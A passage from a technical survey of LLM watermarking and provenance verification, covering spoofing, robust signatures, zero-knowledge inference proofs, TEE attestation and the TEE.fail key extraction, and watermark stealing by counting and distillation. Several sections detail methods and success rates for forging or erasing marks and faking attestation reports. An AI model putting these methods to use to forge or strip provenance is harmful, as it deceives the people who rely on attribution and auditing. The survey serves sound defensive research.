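But a watermark that survives harmless edits also survives harmful ones. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) calls this attack piggyback spoofing. The attacker asks the model for an innocent text, changes a few words to make it false or offensive, and attributes the result to the model. This takes one query and no knowledge of the key, and it gets easier as the watermark gets more robust. In an example from *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), an attacker turned praise into harsh criticism. The share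 of green words fell from 0.95 to 0.85, which is still far above what chance would produce.

In the experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, marked texts of 200 tokens contained about 160 green tokens, and 129 were enough to pass. If each green list depends on the previous token, replacing one token leaves the colours of two tokens to chance, which removes about 0.6 green tokens on average. By a rough calculation, an attacker could therefore replace around 50 of the 200 tokens before a typical text fell to the threshold.

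*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) treats the threat as less serious, because the genuine model still has to write most of the text, which limits what an attacker can make it say, and because there is no clear line between a forged text and an edited one. These points are fair, but 50 words out of 200 are more than enough to reverse the meaning of most paragraphs.

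Christ and Gunn deal with the conflict by having two detectors. One tolerates edits, so a teacher could use it to check whether a model helped to write an essay. The other, meant for attribution, detects only text that matches the model's output word for word, and returns the exact passage that the signature covers. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) gets a similar result without signatures, by mixing a robust mark and a fragile one into every token. If the robust mark is present and the fragile one is damaged, somebody has edited the text. The paper also criticises an earlier scheme, Bileve, because its signature covers the model's token numbers rather than the text that the reader receives. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, which is why Fairoze and colleagues worked with characters.

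The strict detector cannot attribute a passage once even a single comma has been corrected, so a company could disown nearly anything its model wrote if the text had been trivially edited.

### Robust signatures

Lin and colleagues resolve the conflict between robustness and unforgeability by applying them to different texts. An ordinary signature is valid for one exact message, but their robust signature is valid for every text close to the signed one. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a text that is far from everything the company has signed.

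The construction depends on a property-preserving hash, which makes it possible to tell from two hashes whether the texts are close, not just whether they are identical. With an ordinary hash, changing one bit of the text gives a completely different result.

In a toy version, the text has seven bits, numbered 1 to 7, and the three-bit hash is the XOR of the position numbers of all the 1s. The text 1011001 has 1s at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, so its hash is 1. If someone changes the fifth bit, the text becomes 1011101 and the hash becomes 4. The XOR of 1 and 4 is 5, so a verifier who has only the old hash and the new text can work out that the fifth bit has changed, and change it back.

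This hash fails if two positions change, because changes at positions 5 and 6 look the same as a single change at position 3. The verifier therefore also needs an ordinary hash of the original text. After undoing the apparent changes, the verifier hashes the result and checks that it matches the original's hash. The real constructions also combine a code that locates changes with an ordinary hash, but they use longer codes that can locate many changes.

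To sign a text, the company computes its property-preserving hash and signs the hash with an ordinary digital signature. A forger whose text is far from every text the company has signed must either sign the new text's hash, which means breaking the ordinary signature, or reuse a hash the company has already signed, which means finding a distant text that the hash comparison wrongly classifies as close. Finding such a text is infeasible even for someone who knows the hash function and has plenty of time to search.

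That last property is hard to get in other ways. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes a similar scheme for images, in which a neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers that should be similar only if the images look alike. Lin and colleagues recount that, for the networks it evaluated, an attacker could easily find two images that looked nothing alike but had nearly the same numbers.

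In a language model, the software writes the text in blocks and hides each block's robust signature in the next block. The verifier decodes the signatures and checks each block in a long enough chain against the signature in the block after it. No block follows the last one to carry its signature, so a forger can change the last block freely as long as the previous block's signature hidden in it survives. The unprotected share of the text shrinks as the chain gets longer, from half with two blocks to a twentieth with twenty.

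The definition still allows harmful edits, since a signed paragraph with one added "not" passes. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single measure of closeness could match people's judgement of who is responsible for a text, so they propose recoverability. The verifier uses the hash to locate the changes and reconstruct the original passage, and a reader can then compare the two versions and decide whether the model or the editor is to blame. If the verification key is public, anyone can recover the original text, including the names that somebody replaced in an AI-written letter before posting it.

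The scheme has several limits:

- *It only tolerates substitutions.* The hash compares texts position by position, so an inserted word shifts everything after it and spoils the block. A chain further on may still pass if enough of the text is left. Lin and colleagues think that signatures that also tolerate insertions and deletions are within reach, but they haven't built any.
- *The public version tolerates fewer changes.* With a pseudorandom code as the carrier, the watermark survives changes to a constant fraction of each block, but the decoding key has to stay secret. With the method of Fairoze and colleagues, anyone can decode, but the fraction of changes it survives shrinks as the blocks get longer.
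- *The signatures are long.* Their length grows in proportion to the block they sign, and all of it has to fit into the next block.

### A ledger to define the right answer

Papers define closeness differently, which makes their guarantees hard to compare. Two months before they introduced robust signatures with a third researcher, Song and Shahabi (2025) proposed a common standard in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*. They imagine a ledger that records every prompt and response a model has ever handled. A fixed rule then determines from the ledger whether a given text is attributable to the model's owner. For example, the rule could accept only exact extracts from a response, or it could also accept texts that differ from such an extract in at most 5% of places.

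This ledger defines the correct answer, and nobody has to maintain it. A watermark is faithful if no efficient adversary can find a text on which the detector and the rule disagree, even after querying both the model and the detector. A forger succeeds by finding a false positive, a text that the detector accepts but the rule rejects. Someone trying to remove the mark wants the reverse, a false negative.

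Song and Shahabi also argue that the usual guarantee against false positives is too narrow even for honest writers, because it assumes that their text is independent of the key. Someone who reads AI-written text every day and picks up its phrases may write text that no longer meets this assumption.

The framework also separates the technical question of whether a detector follows a rule, which cryptographers can settle with a proof, from the political question of whether the rule is fair. A company, a court or a regulator has to decide how much of a text somebody can change before the company stops being responsible for it.

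### A public signature behind a secret decoder

*MERKLESPEECH* (Ono, 2026) presents a system, with working code, for recorded speech with signatures that anyone can check. The software cuts a recording into two-second pieces and computes a 256-bit fingerprint of the sound in each. It hashes the fingerprints, then combines the hashes in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the publisher signs only the final hash. To show that a piece belongs to a recording of 1,024 pieces, the publisher needs to supply only ten other hashes from the tree.

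A public repository stores the signature and the tree. A watermark in each piece carries an identifier and the piece's number, so a listener who finds a short clip can look up the right entry. This helps because signed metadata attached to a file usually stops matching once a platform re-encodes the audio.

For each piece, the verifier then reports whether the watermark leads to an entry with a valid signature and whether the fingerprint exactly matches the signed one. The first check is designed to survive resampling, filtering and moderate noise. A piece that passes only the first check has changed since the publisher signed it, so a listener can see which parts of the recording were altered.

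Every step after the lookup uses public information, but the lookup depends on a secret permutation, which determines where in the sound the software hides the watermark. As Ono states, a listener therefore needs either a decoder released by the publisher or an online service run by it. Releasing the decoder risks exposing the secret, and running a service makes listeners depend on the publisher again, which public signatures should prevent. A forger who learned the permutation could attach a genuine identifier to a fake recording. The recording would pass the first test but fail the second, as long as the fingerprint reflected the difference.

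### Objections to public watermarks

Companies usually keep their watermark detectors private because access to one could help an attacker remove the mark. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much a public detector helps an attacker. They tested four versions of the Gumbel and green-list watermarks. Without any detector, a paraphrasing model removed the mark from between 70% and 95% of texts. With a detector that answered only yes or no, the range was 81% to 99%, and the texts changed slightly less. A detector that showed the score of every token raised the success of paraphrasing to almost 100%, and for one watermark it raised the success of replacing a tenth of the words from 1.5% to 72%.

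So a yes-or-no detector doesn't make removing a signature much easier, mainly because removal is already easy. That ease weakens one use that Fairoze and colleagues have in mind, in which a company refutes an accusation by pointing out that a text lacks its signature. Although a valid signature is good evidence that the model wrote a text, a missing one is hardly evidence that the model didn't write it, because the user may have removed the signature by paraphrasing.

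Milis and colleagues also offer a compromise for ordinary watermarks. The software chooses each token with one of two keys, picked at random, and the company publishes only one of them. An attacker who uses the public detector will mostly shift the public score, so a large gap between the public and private scores suggests tampering. There is no proof that this method is secure, and careful attackers who could see token scores still got about 45% of their forgeries past both tests. Milis and colleagues chose it because they think no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

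Another objection is that text often leaves too little free choice to embed a signature. The proofs assume a minimum amount of randomness in every stretch of text, and *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) calls this unrealistic for current models. Error correction helps with an occasional predictable word like "Rex", but not with a page of code or a quotation, and a short answer has no room for a signature. Lin and colleagues reply that their guarantee against forgery doesn't depend on randomness, which is a good partial answer. In predictable text the software may fail to embed the signature, so a genuine text goes unrecognised, but a forger still can't produce a valid signature.

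These signature schemes have also had very little practical testing. Fairoze and colleagues timed their software on ten prompts, Ono enrolled 200 recordings, and Lin and colleagues report no experiments. Google's live test of SynthID-Text was far larger. A larger trial of signatures could show how often real answers are long and varied enough to carry one, and how much computation the repeated sampling takes. These seem to be the main obstacles to using signatures. On forgery, supporters can answer that signatures are already among the best-tested tools in cryptography, and that a larger trial wouldn't make them any harder to forge.

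### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A signature shows that the company vouches for a text, not which model wrote it. A company that serves a cheap model under an expensive model's name can still sign the output. A zero-knowledge proof addresses this by convincing a verifier that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private numbers, here the model's parameters.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters. With each answer, it then sends a proof that the committed model produces this output from this prompt. To build this proof, software rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck verifies these sums in rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the provider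 answers with a short polynomial, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a provider that lied about the total will almost certainly fail one of them. For functions such as the exponentials in softmax, the provider shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.

Checking a proof is cheap, but producing one is not. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the costs that the developers of several systems report:

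| System | Model | Cost of proving | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 graphics chip |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | Up to 174 tokens per minute | Server CPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Up to 86 tokens per minute | Server CPU |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 0.3 seconds per token | Server CPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | One H100 graphics chip |

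The proofs are slow to produce partly because graphics chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while the proofs use whole numbers of up to about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, which takes far more memory than the model itself. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a pass over 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model tested and 526 seconds for the largest, on 32 CPU threads. Short texts took more time per token, since going from 4 tokens to 32 increased the total time only by a factor of about 1.8.

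Attestable reports 53 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone reads. The figure comes from the company's blog, and Xia and colleagues warn that none of these numbers are directly comparable, because the systems differ in security level and numerical precision. If other systems can match Attestable's rate, speed will no longer be a reason to reject proofs for models of that size. Price may still be a reason, because the rate is for one request at a time, and providers normally keep costs down by having each chip handle many requests together.

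Researchers are also trying other ways to reduce the delay. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, so many machines can work in parallel, and verification takes about 22 milliseconds for a 12-layer model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up part of the guarantee. The provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the network. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation. But the security of this method depends on an assumption about how well the intermediate values distinguish one model from another, which has to be tested by experiment rather than proved.

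Even a complete proof shows only that the provider ran the model it committed to. If the model is open, anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights and compare. If it is closed, the customer can tell that the provider used the same parameters each time, but someone with access has to confirm that those parameters belong to the advertised model. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured also convert the model to integers first, so they certify a rounded copy, and rounding is one of the substitutions customers complain about. For customers who can't wait for a proof or afford one, Xia and colleagues point to trusted hardware, which is fast but requires trusting the chip's maker.

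## The case for a key sealed in hardware

A customer who trusts a chip's maker can use the chip to check which model a provider is running. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the processor isolates and whose memory it encrypts. This is supposed to lock out even the administrator. The processor holds a private key that the provider can't read, and uses it to sign a statement of what is running in the TEE.

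Cai and colleagues recommend this approach after finding that audits of text alone could hardly tell a model from a copy with rounded weights. Unlike a sample of answers, a hash of the weights contains no randomness, so an honest provider can't fail the check just because it uses an unusual temperature. The check can also detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model on only a few requests, as long as the customer can tie each answer to the hardware.

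### How a chip vouches for software

Attestation usually goes through five steps:

1. *The maker installs a key.* During manufacture, the maker puts a secret key into each chip. It also certifies the matching public key, in a chain of signatures that leads back to the maker's own root key.
2. *The machine measures what it loads.* Before it runs each piece of software, from the firmware to the program that serves the model, it hashes that piece and adds the result to a register.
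3. *The customer sends a challenge.* This is a new random number, called a nonce.
4. *The chip signs a report.* The report contains the measurements, the nonce and the hash of a public key that the software generated inside the TEE.
5. *The customer checks the report.* The customer's software follows the certificates back to the maker, looks for the nonce, and compares the measurements with published values for the approved software.

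If the register contains $m$ and the next piece of software is $c$, the new value is

$$m' = \text{Hash}(m \,\|\, \text{Hash}(c))$$

The register accepts only updates of this form, so a later program can't erase the evidence of what ran before it. The nonce stops the provider from replaying a report it saved while running the right software.

Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes a commercial version. The customer's software checks the attestation on every connection and sends nothing if a check fails. The graphics chip produces separate evidence, which an Nvidia service verifies. On Intel machines, an Intel service handles the nonce and issues a token valid for a few minutes.

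Graphics chips need their own TEE because they do most of a language model's computation. Before they had one, a system called Slalom used a protected CPU to check an unprotected graphics chip, as *From Models to Services* (2026) recounts. The CPU hides a private input $X$ by adding a random matrix $R$, then sends $X + R$ to the graphics chip to be multiplied by the weights $W$. It subtracts $RW$, computed in advance, from the answer to get the result $Y$. To check $Y$, the CPU picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether $Yr = X(Wr)$. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole multiplication, and a wrong $Y$ is very unlikely to pass if $r$ comes from a large enough range. Nvidia has built TEEs into its data-centre chips since the H100 generation, so the whole calculation can now stay in protected hardware.

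### Covering the weights

A basic attestation report describes the machine as it starts up, so it doesn't cover the model's weights, which the server reads from disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from TEEs, uses a Merkle tree to cover the weights as well, the same structure that Ono uses for recordings.

Tinfoil splits the weights into blocks of 4 kilobytes and builds a tree in which each hash covers up to 128 items below it. A model of 140 gigabytes has about 34 million blocks, so the tree needs only four levels. The tree adds about 0.8% to the storage. The final hash goes into the machine's start-up settings, which the chip measures. Whenever the server reads a block, the operating system checks it against the tree and returns an error if it doesn't match. The checks make loading from a fast disk about 80% slower but have no effect once the weights are in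 the graphics chip's memory.

A customer can check the final hash against the advertised model only if the model's weights are public, as with the commitment in a zero-knowledge proof.

### Whether the reply came from the attested machine

A provider could keep one genuine machine to answer challenges and send its customers' requests to a cheaper one. The public key in the attestation report is meant to prevent this, because the matching private key never leaves the TEE. Cohere's customers encrypt their requests to the attested key, so no other machine can read them. Cohere also includes an attestation certificate with every response. Phala's *Attestation* describes signed receipts, which the customer can check with a key listed in the report.

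These links are only as trustworthy as the software at each end. Phala's report identifies its gateway, the program that receives requests, so the customer also has to know that the gateway sends them only to protected model servers. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that a Phala server breached that autumn was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

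The attested software can also have flaws. In November 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in the model-serving software at NEAR AI, another provider that uses TEEs, and ran malicious code. Measurements taken at start-up don't detect code introduced later in this way. Customers therefore depend on someone having read the software's code carefully, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that NEAR AI and Phala build on. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a weakness in the encryption used by the reseller Venice.

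Some of the code isn't public. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only one component of Nvidia's system, a driver module, was open source. Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that auditors can inspect it, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

### Costs and availability

Attestation takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one H100. With 64 requests at a time, the TEE reduced output from 971 tokens per second to 943, a loss of about 3%. With a single request the loss was 15%, but busy providers rarely serve one request at a time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip, which shrank as the inputs and the number of simultaneous requests grew.

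Protection may slow models down more when they need several chips. When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model over two Intel CPUs, one kind of TEE reduced throughput by 12% to 24%, partly because the machine had to encrypt everything that passed between the processors. Tinfoil (2026) reports an overhead of 33% to 38% for GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips. That test ran with tools attached for inspecting the model's internals, and Tinfoil considers the figure higher than usual. There is good evidence that the slowdown is small for models that fit on one chip, but less evidence for the largest models.

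Several companies now offer attested inference or are testing it:

- *Cohere* launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. Its verification guide covers the firmware, operating system, serving software and graphics chip, but doesn't mention a measurement of the weights.
- *Tinfoil* serves open models and commits to their weights. In February 2026, it knew of no other provider that gave this guarantee.
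- *Phala and NEAR AI* also use TEEs. Miller estimates that providers of this kind handle at most 0.5% of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access.
- *OpenAI* announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports.
- *Anthropic* has published design principles for such a system in a white paper by Anthropic and its collaborators.

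These companies mainly use attestation to promise privacy. A customer who wants to know that nobody else can read their prompts needs to trust the software, but may not care which weights it loads. Someone checking for model substitution also needs a commitment to the weights.

*From Models to Services* concludes that TEEs guard against a dishonest provider only if the provider agrees to let customers verify it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that this kind of attestation requires particular graphics chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker's root keys, since whoever holds those keys could certify a fake chip.

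### Keys recovered from trusted machines

The approach depends on nobody being able to extract the private key from the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a small company announced that they had extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors to which they had physical access (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Intel's checks rated these machines as fully up to date. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for a comparable set-up. The team had published a related attack on older Intel machines a few weeks earlier.

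Someone with such a key can sign a report for any software on any computer, and the report will pass the customer's check. The signature algorithm works as intended, but the protected chip did not sign the report.

The result also undermined attestation for graphics chips, and the researchers didn't need Nvidia's keys to do it. A graphics chip can show that it is genuine, but the customer relies on the CPU's report to know that the chip belongs to the machine doing the work. After forging the CPU's report, Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of a graphics chip in a different computer as their own. They ran a language-model application without TEE protection, and it still passed Nvidia's check. A dishonest provider could use the same weakness to serve a cheap model with a report for an expensive one.

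The chip makers did not promise a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said that it still does not design its TEEs to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, and ruled out mitigations. Chuang and colleagues had also recovered secret keys from software running in one of AMD's TEEs. They report that Intel indicated it couldn't correct the underlying problem in existing processors with an update. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists protective updates from December 2025 for another physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope.

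### Checking where the machine is

Since the makers won't defend against physical attacks, customers have to know who can touch the machine, which an ordinary report doesn't show. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 overview, explains that a report from a rented Intel machine at Google used to look the same as one from a machine in an attacker's basement. It also says that every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or added restrictions afterwards.

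Google has since introduced a public registry of its machines. Each Intel report contains an identifier for the host computer, which a customer can look up to see whether the computer is Google's. Flashbots, a research group that uses TEEs for blockchain software, has added this lookup to its verification tools. Intel has proposed a more general system, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which any data-centre operator can sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. When the overview appeared, Intel hadn't yet released the tools for it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes another way to tie a report to a known data centre. The method's developers tested it on Google's machines.

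Knowing the location doesn't help if the host attacks the TEE through software. In 2026, researchers presented Fabricked, an attack of this kind on AMD processors. A malicious cloud host could use it to forge attestation reports without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

### When the party under test owns the machine

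Intel and AMD designed their server TEEs for data centres whose operators handle physical security. This makes sense for a hospital that rents a server from a cloud company and worries about hackers. In model verification, the suspect is the provider, which may own the server and so may have physical access to the machine that holds the secret key.

Attestation is therefore much more convincing when the provider rents its machines. Suppose a reseller serves an open model from Google's data centre and commits to the weights. The customer can check the weights against the published model and the machine against Google's registry. The reseller would need help from someone at Google to forge the report by a physical attack. That person would be risking their job and Google's reputation to save the reseller money on computing.

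A provider with its own servers needs no accomplice at another company. $1,000 probably wouldn't deter a small operator, which would soon recover the money by serving a cheaper model. A large company would have more to lose, and several employees would probably have to know about the tampering. Attestation still makes cheating harder for a large company, because without it, quietly switching to a rounded copy at busy times takes only a change of settings. But a location check adds nothing when the provider owns the servers, since it only confirms that the suspect has the machine. Intel's endorsement would have the same weakness, because a provider with its own data centre would be signing for its own machines.

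## Can an imitator learn the key from marked outputs?

Unlike an attestation key, which stays inside its chip unless somebody attacks the hardware, a watermark key influences every answer the model writes, and anyone can collect those answers. The first dispute about secret keys is over how much a forger can learn about the key from them.

### How a watermark leaks

The detector has only the text and the key, so the software must favour the same tokens whenever the same context comes up. A forger can look for this regularity by counting. Suppose the software computes each green list from the previous token alone. After "very", an ordinary model that hesitates between "big" and "large" writes "large" 50% of the time, while the marked model writes it 60% of the time. If the forger has seen the marked model make this choice 400 times, the difference amounts to four standard errors:

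$$\frac{0.60 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 400}} = \frac{0.10}{0.025} = 4$$

Chance alone would produce such an excess about three times in 100,000. If the mark were half as strong, raising the share only to 55%, the forger would need 1,600 sightings for equally strong evidence. The forger can estimate the 50% baseline with an ordinary model of their own.

A collection of 30,000 answers with 800 tokens each contains 24 million tokens. If "the" accounts for one token in twenty, the forger sees what follows it more than a million times. But if the software computes the lists from the last four tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{20}$ possible contexts. Most of the contexts in the collection occur only once, and the forger can learn almost nothing about a list from one occurrence.

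A longer context makes the mark harder to learn but easier to erase, because the detector can use a token only if the token and its whole context survive editing. If an editor replaces 20% of the tokens at random, $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of tokens remain usable with a one-token context, but only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ with a four-token context.

### Training a model to write marked text

A forger can train a model on marked text until it produces the mark by itself, without counting anything explicitly. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* and called it watermark distillation. They had Llama 2 7B write 640,000 marked passages of 256 tokens, then trained an unmarked copy of the model on them. The copy wrote 5,000 passages with ordinary sampling, and the genuine detector gave each a p-value, which is low when the mark is strong. The table shows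 the median p-value for different context lengths. For unmarked text, it would be 0.5.

| Tokens in the context | Green lists | Gumbel sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one fixed list) | 0.000000000000002 | not tested |
| 1 | 0.0000008 | not tested |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.00000000000000003 |
| 3 | not tested | 0.006 |
| 4 | not tested | 0.3 |

With both watermarks, the student learned much less when the context was longer. It still learned something with a four-token context, and more data kept improving the results. In a variant where the student could see the teacher's probabilities, five times as much training lowered the median for two-token green lists from 0.1 to 0.012. A forger wouldn't normally have those probabilities, but the result suggests that a longer context delays learning but doesn't prevent it.

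Gu and colleagues also tested whether a watermark could be forged. They watermarked Llama 2-Chat, using green lists computed from the previous token, and trained Alpaca-7B, a model with few safeguards, on its harmless answers. Llama 2-Chat had refused every request in a set of toxic questions, but the trained Alpaca gave harmful answers to 71% of them. The median p-value of these answers was 0.002, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would have accepted more than half of them as watermarked, while one set to 0.1% would have rejected most. They concluded that a watermark can show that a text is machine-written but shouldn't be used to blame a particular model.

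### Watermark stealing

Counting turned out to be cheaper than training and to work better. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, built the first automated attack of this kind, which needs no access to the detector:

1. The forger sends the marked model 30,000 prompts and saves the answers. At ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, this cost $42.
2. The forger gives the same prompts to an ordinary open model, to learn what unmarked text looks like.
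3. For each token and context, the forger divides the token's frequency in the marked text by its frequency in the unmarked text. A ratio above 1 suggests that the token is green. The forger caps the ratio at 2 to limit the effect of outliers.
4. The forger writes new text with an open model, and raises the logit of each token in proportion to its score.

The main target was SelfHash, a green-list scheme that researchers had considered safe from forgery. To decide whether a candidate token is green, SelfHash hashes the candidate and the three tokens before it, then combines only the smallest hash with the candidate. At most one of the three earlier tokens therefore affects the result. A token with a very small hash will decide the outcome almost wherever it appears, so the forger can study it as if it were a one-token context. When Jovanović and colleagues removed this shortcut from the attack,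 the success rate in one test fell from around 80% to below 50%.

With the full attack, over 80% of the forgeries both passed a detector set to a false-positive rate of one in a thousand and were good answers according to GPT-4. The success rate levelled off at about 10,000 marked answers, which would have cost about $14. The attack succeeded with 54% to 77% of forgeries against a variant that adds the hashes of all three earlier tokens. The forger did just as well on harmful subjects, even though the victim's answers were harmless.

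The forger can also use the same scores to remove the mark. If the forger lowers the logits of tokens that are probably green while a paraphrasing model rewrites a long text, the mark disappears in over 80% of cases, compared with almost none when the paraphraser works alone. This complicates the choice between long and short contexts, because a short context protects the mark against careless editing but not against an editor who has first learned the lists.

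### Attacks since 2024

*Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that did as well with 2,000 marked texts as the 2024 attack did with 10,000. A forger usually doesn't know which of the preceding tokens affect the lists, so the attack keeps a separate table of scores for each of the eight combinations of the last three positions. At each step, it uses the table that best fits the marked text.

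When each attack had 10,000 texts and the false-positive rate was 1%, the detector accepted 36% to 48% of the new attack's green-list forgeries, compared with 6% to 19% of the older one's. For SynthID-Text, it accepted only 4% to 13% of the new attack's forgeries. *DITTO*, a framework from 2025, also forges marks by distillation.

Their attack was much less successful against green lists with a four-token context, possibly only because it used just the previous three tokens. They measured success by the chance that a forgery outscores an unmarked text, which is 50% for a worthless forgery. The chance was between 86% and 91% for contexts of one to three tokens, and 61% for four. In the shorter cases, the best single table was always the one for the oldest token in the context, which suggests that the lists depended on that token alone. With a four-token context, the attack didn't include that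 token. A forger who looked back one position further might have done as well as with the shorter contexts.

*Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, by Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), provides better evidence for long contexts. They tried counting, distillation and the attack by Jovanović and colleagues on several watermarks, and also tried to erase each mark by editing. The table shows the share of forgeries from the best forging method that the detector accepted, at a 5% false-positive rate, and the share of its ability to recognise marked text that the detector lost after the most damaging edit. Each range covers two models.

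| Watermark | What selects the favoured tokens | Forgeries accepted | Signal erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing (one fixed list) | 100% | 15–18% |
| Green lists | Previous token | 90–94% | 37–41% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 87–94% | 22–25% |
| Green lists | Previous four tokens | 5–7% | 80–93% |
| SynthID-Text | Previous four tokens | 6–9% | 66–68% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33–56% | 53–60% |

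Since a worthless forgery passes 5% of the time by chance, the forgers learned almost nothing about the two watermarks with four-token contexts. According to Carmona and colleagues, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all now watermark their models' text, but the study covers only Google's published scheme because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI run are not public.

But these forgers had at most 12,000 marked texts, whereas Gu and colleagues used 640,000 and Google's own test of user feedback involved about 20 million responses. They also collected continuations of ordinary documents, whereas a paying customer can choose prompts that make particular contexts recur. A forged text of 200 tokens contains only about 200 contexts, so seeing each one 400 times would take 80,000 short requests, provided the model could be induced to write each context and then continue freely. The model would be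 unlikely to refuse, because most four-word fragments of a harmful text are harmless on their own. Jovanović and colleagues mention a removal attack by Wu and Chandrasekaran that already sends new queries for every token it writes. A four-token context therefore seems to protect well against someone who collects a few thousand ordinary answers, but its resistance to a forger who sends many chosen prompts is largely untested.

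### Choosing at random among several keys

Counting works because every marked text shows the same preferences. In July 2025, Aremu and colleagues proposed that a company hold several keys and pick one at random for each request. The detector tries all of them and accepts a text only if exactly one key gives a positive result. A forger who learns from a mixture of texts will tend to imitate all the keys at once, so the detector will reject the result.

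Suppose there are $r$ keys, and a forged text triggers each of them independently with probability $p$. The chance that it triggers exactly one is

$$r\,p\,(1-p)^{r-1}$$

The forger does best when each of the $r$ keys responds with probability $1/r$. With four keys, this limits the chance of success to $4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^3 \approx 42\%$, however many marked texts the forger has collected. Adding more keys lowers the limit only slightly, towards 37%. This guarantee is much weaker than a cryptographer would want, and it assumes that the forger can't sort the texts by key and that the keys respond independently.

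In experiments, the defence did much better than the limit. The counting attack produced accepted harmful texts in 64% to 87% of attempts with one key, but in only 15% to 26% with four. For distillation, the rate fell from 74–82% to 1–6%. Much of this improvement comes from the rule that a text must trigger exactly one key. In a test with a larger model, accepting any text that triggered at least one of four keys let through 45% to 51% of forgeries, while the stricter rule let through about 20%. The detector missed only 3% of genuine texts.

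When a text triggers two keys, the company also learns that somebody may be forging its mark, whereas a failed forgery under a single key looks like ordinary text. But an honest user can trigger two keys by pasting two genuine answers together, so Aremu and colleagues recommend sending such texts for review.

The weak point is the assumption that the forger can't sort the texts by key. Aremu and colleagues gave one attacker 5,000 texts per key, each labelled with its key. A classifier trained on them identified the key of a new text 92% of the time, and forgeries based on the largest group then succeeded 65% of the time. A real forger wouldn't have the labels, but could still try to group the texts by their word preferences. This worked up to 62% of the time against a fixed green list and 45% against SelfHash. Success fell to 1% or less when the attacker didn't know SelfHash's settings, but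 under Kerckhoffs' principle, security shouldn't depend on keeping those settings secret.

Using several keys thus makes forgery harder, but forgery still works because each key has stable preferences. A forger who can separate the texts by key can attack the keys one at a time. Aremu and colleagues say that they have not established cryptographic unforgeability. The method also does not stop piggyback forgery, in which somebody edits a few words of a genuine text.

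### Changing the list once per sentence

Carmona and colleagues argue that researchers should study forgery and removal together, because an attacker who knows the design will choose whichever is easier. A watermark can look secure when it is tested against only one of them. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark that uses a four-token context, while an attacker can learn to forge one that uses a fixed list by counting words. They score each watermark by its worse result on the two attacks, and designed KeyedLex to do well on that score.

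KeyedLex has four secret green lists and uses one for each sentence. The software calculates what share of the previous sentence's words are nouns, verbs, pronouns and so on, and assigns that sentence to one of four grammatical groups, each with its own list. It would use the same list after "A bird sang in the tree" as after "The child slept on a sofa", because both contain the same mix of word classes. Everything except the contents of the lists can be public.

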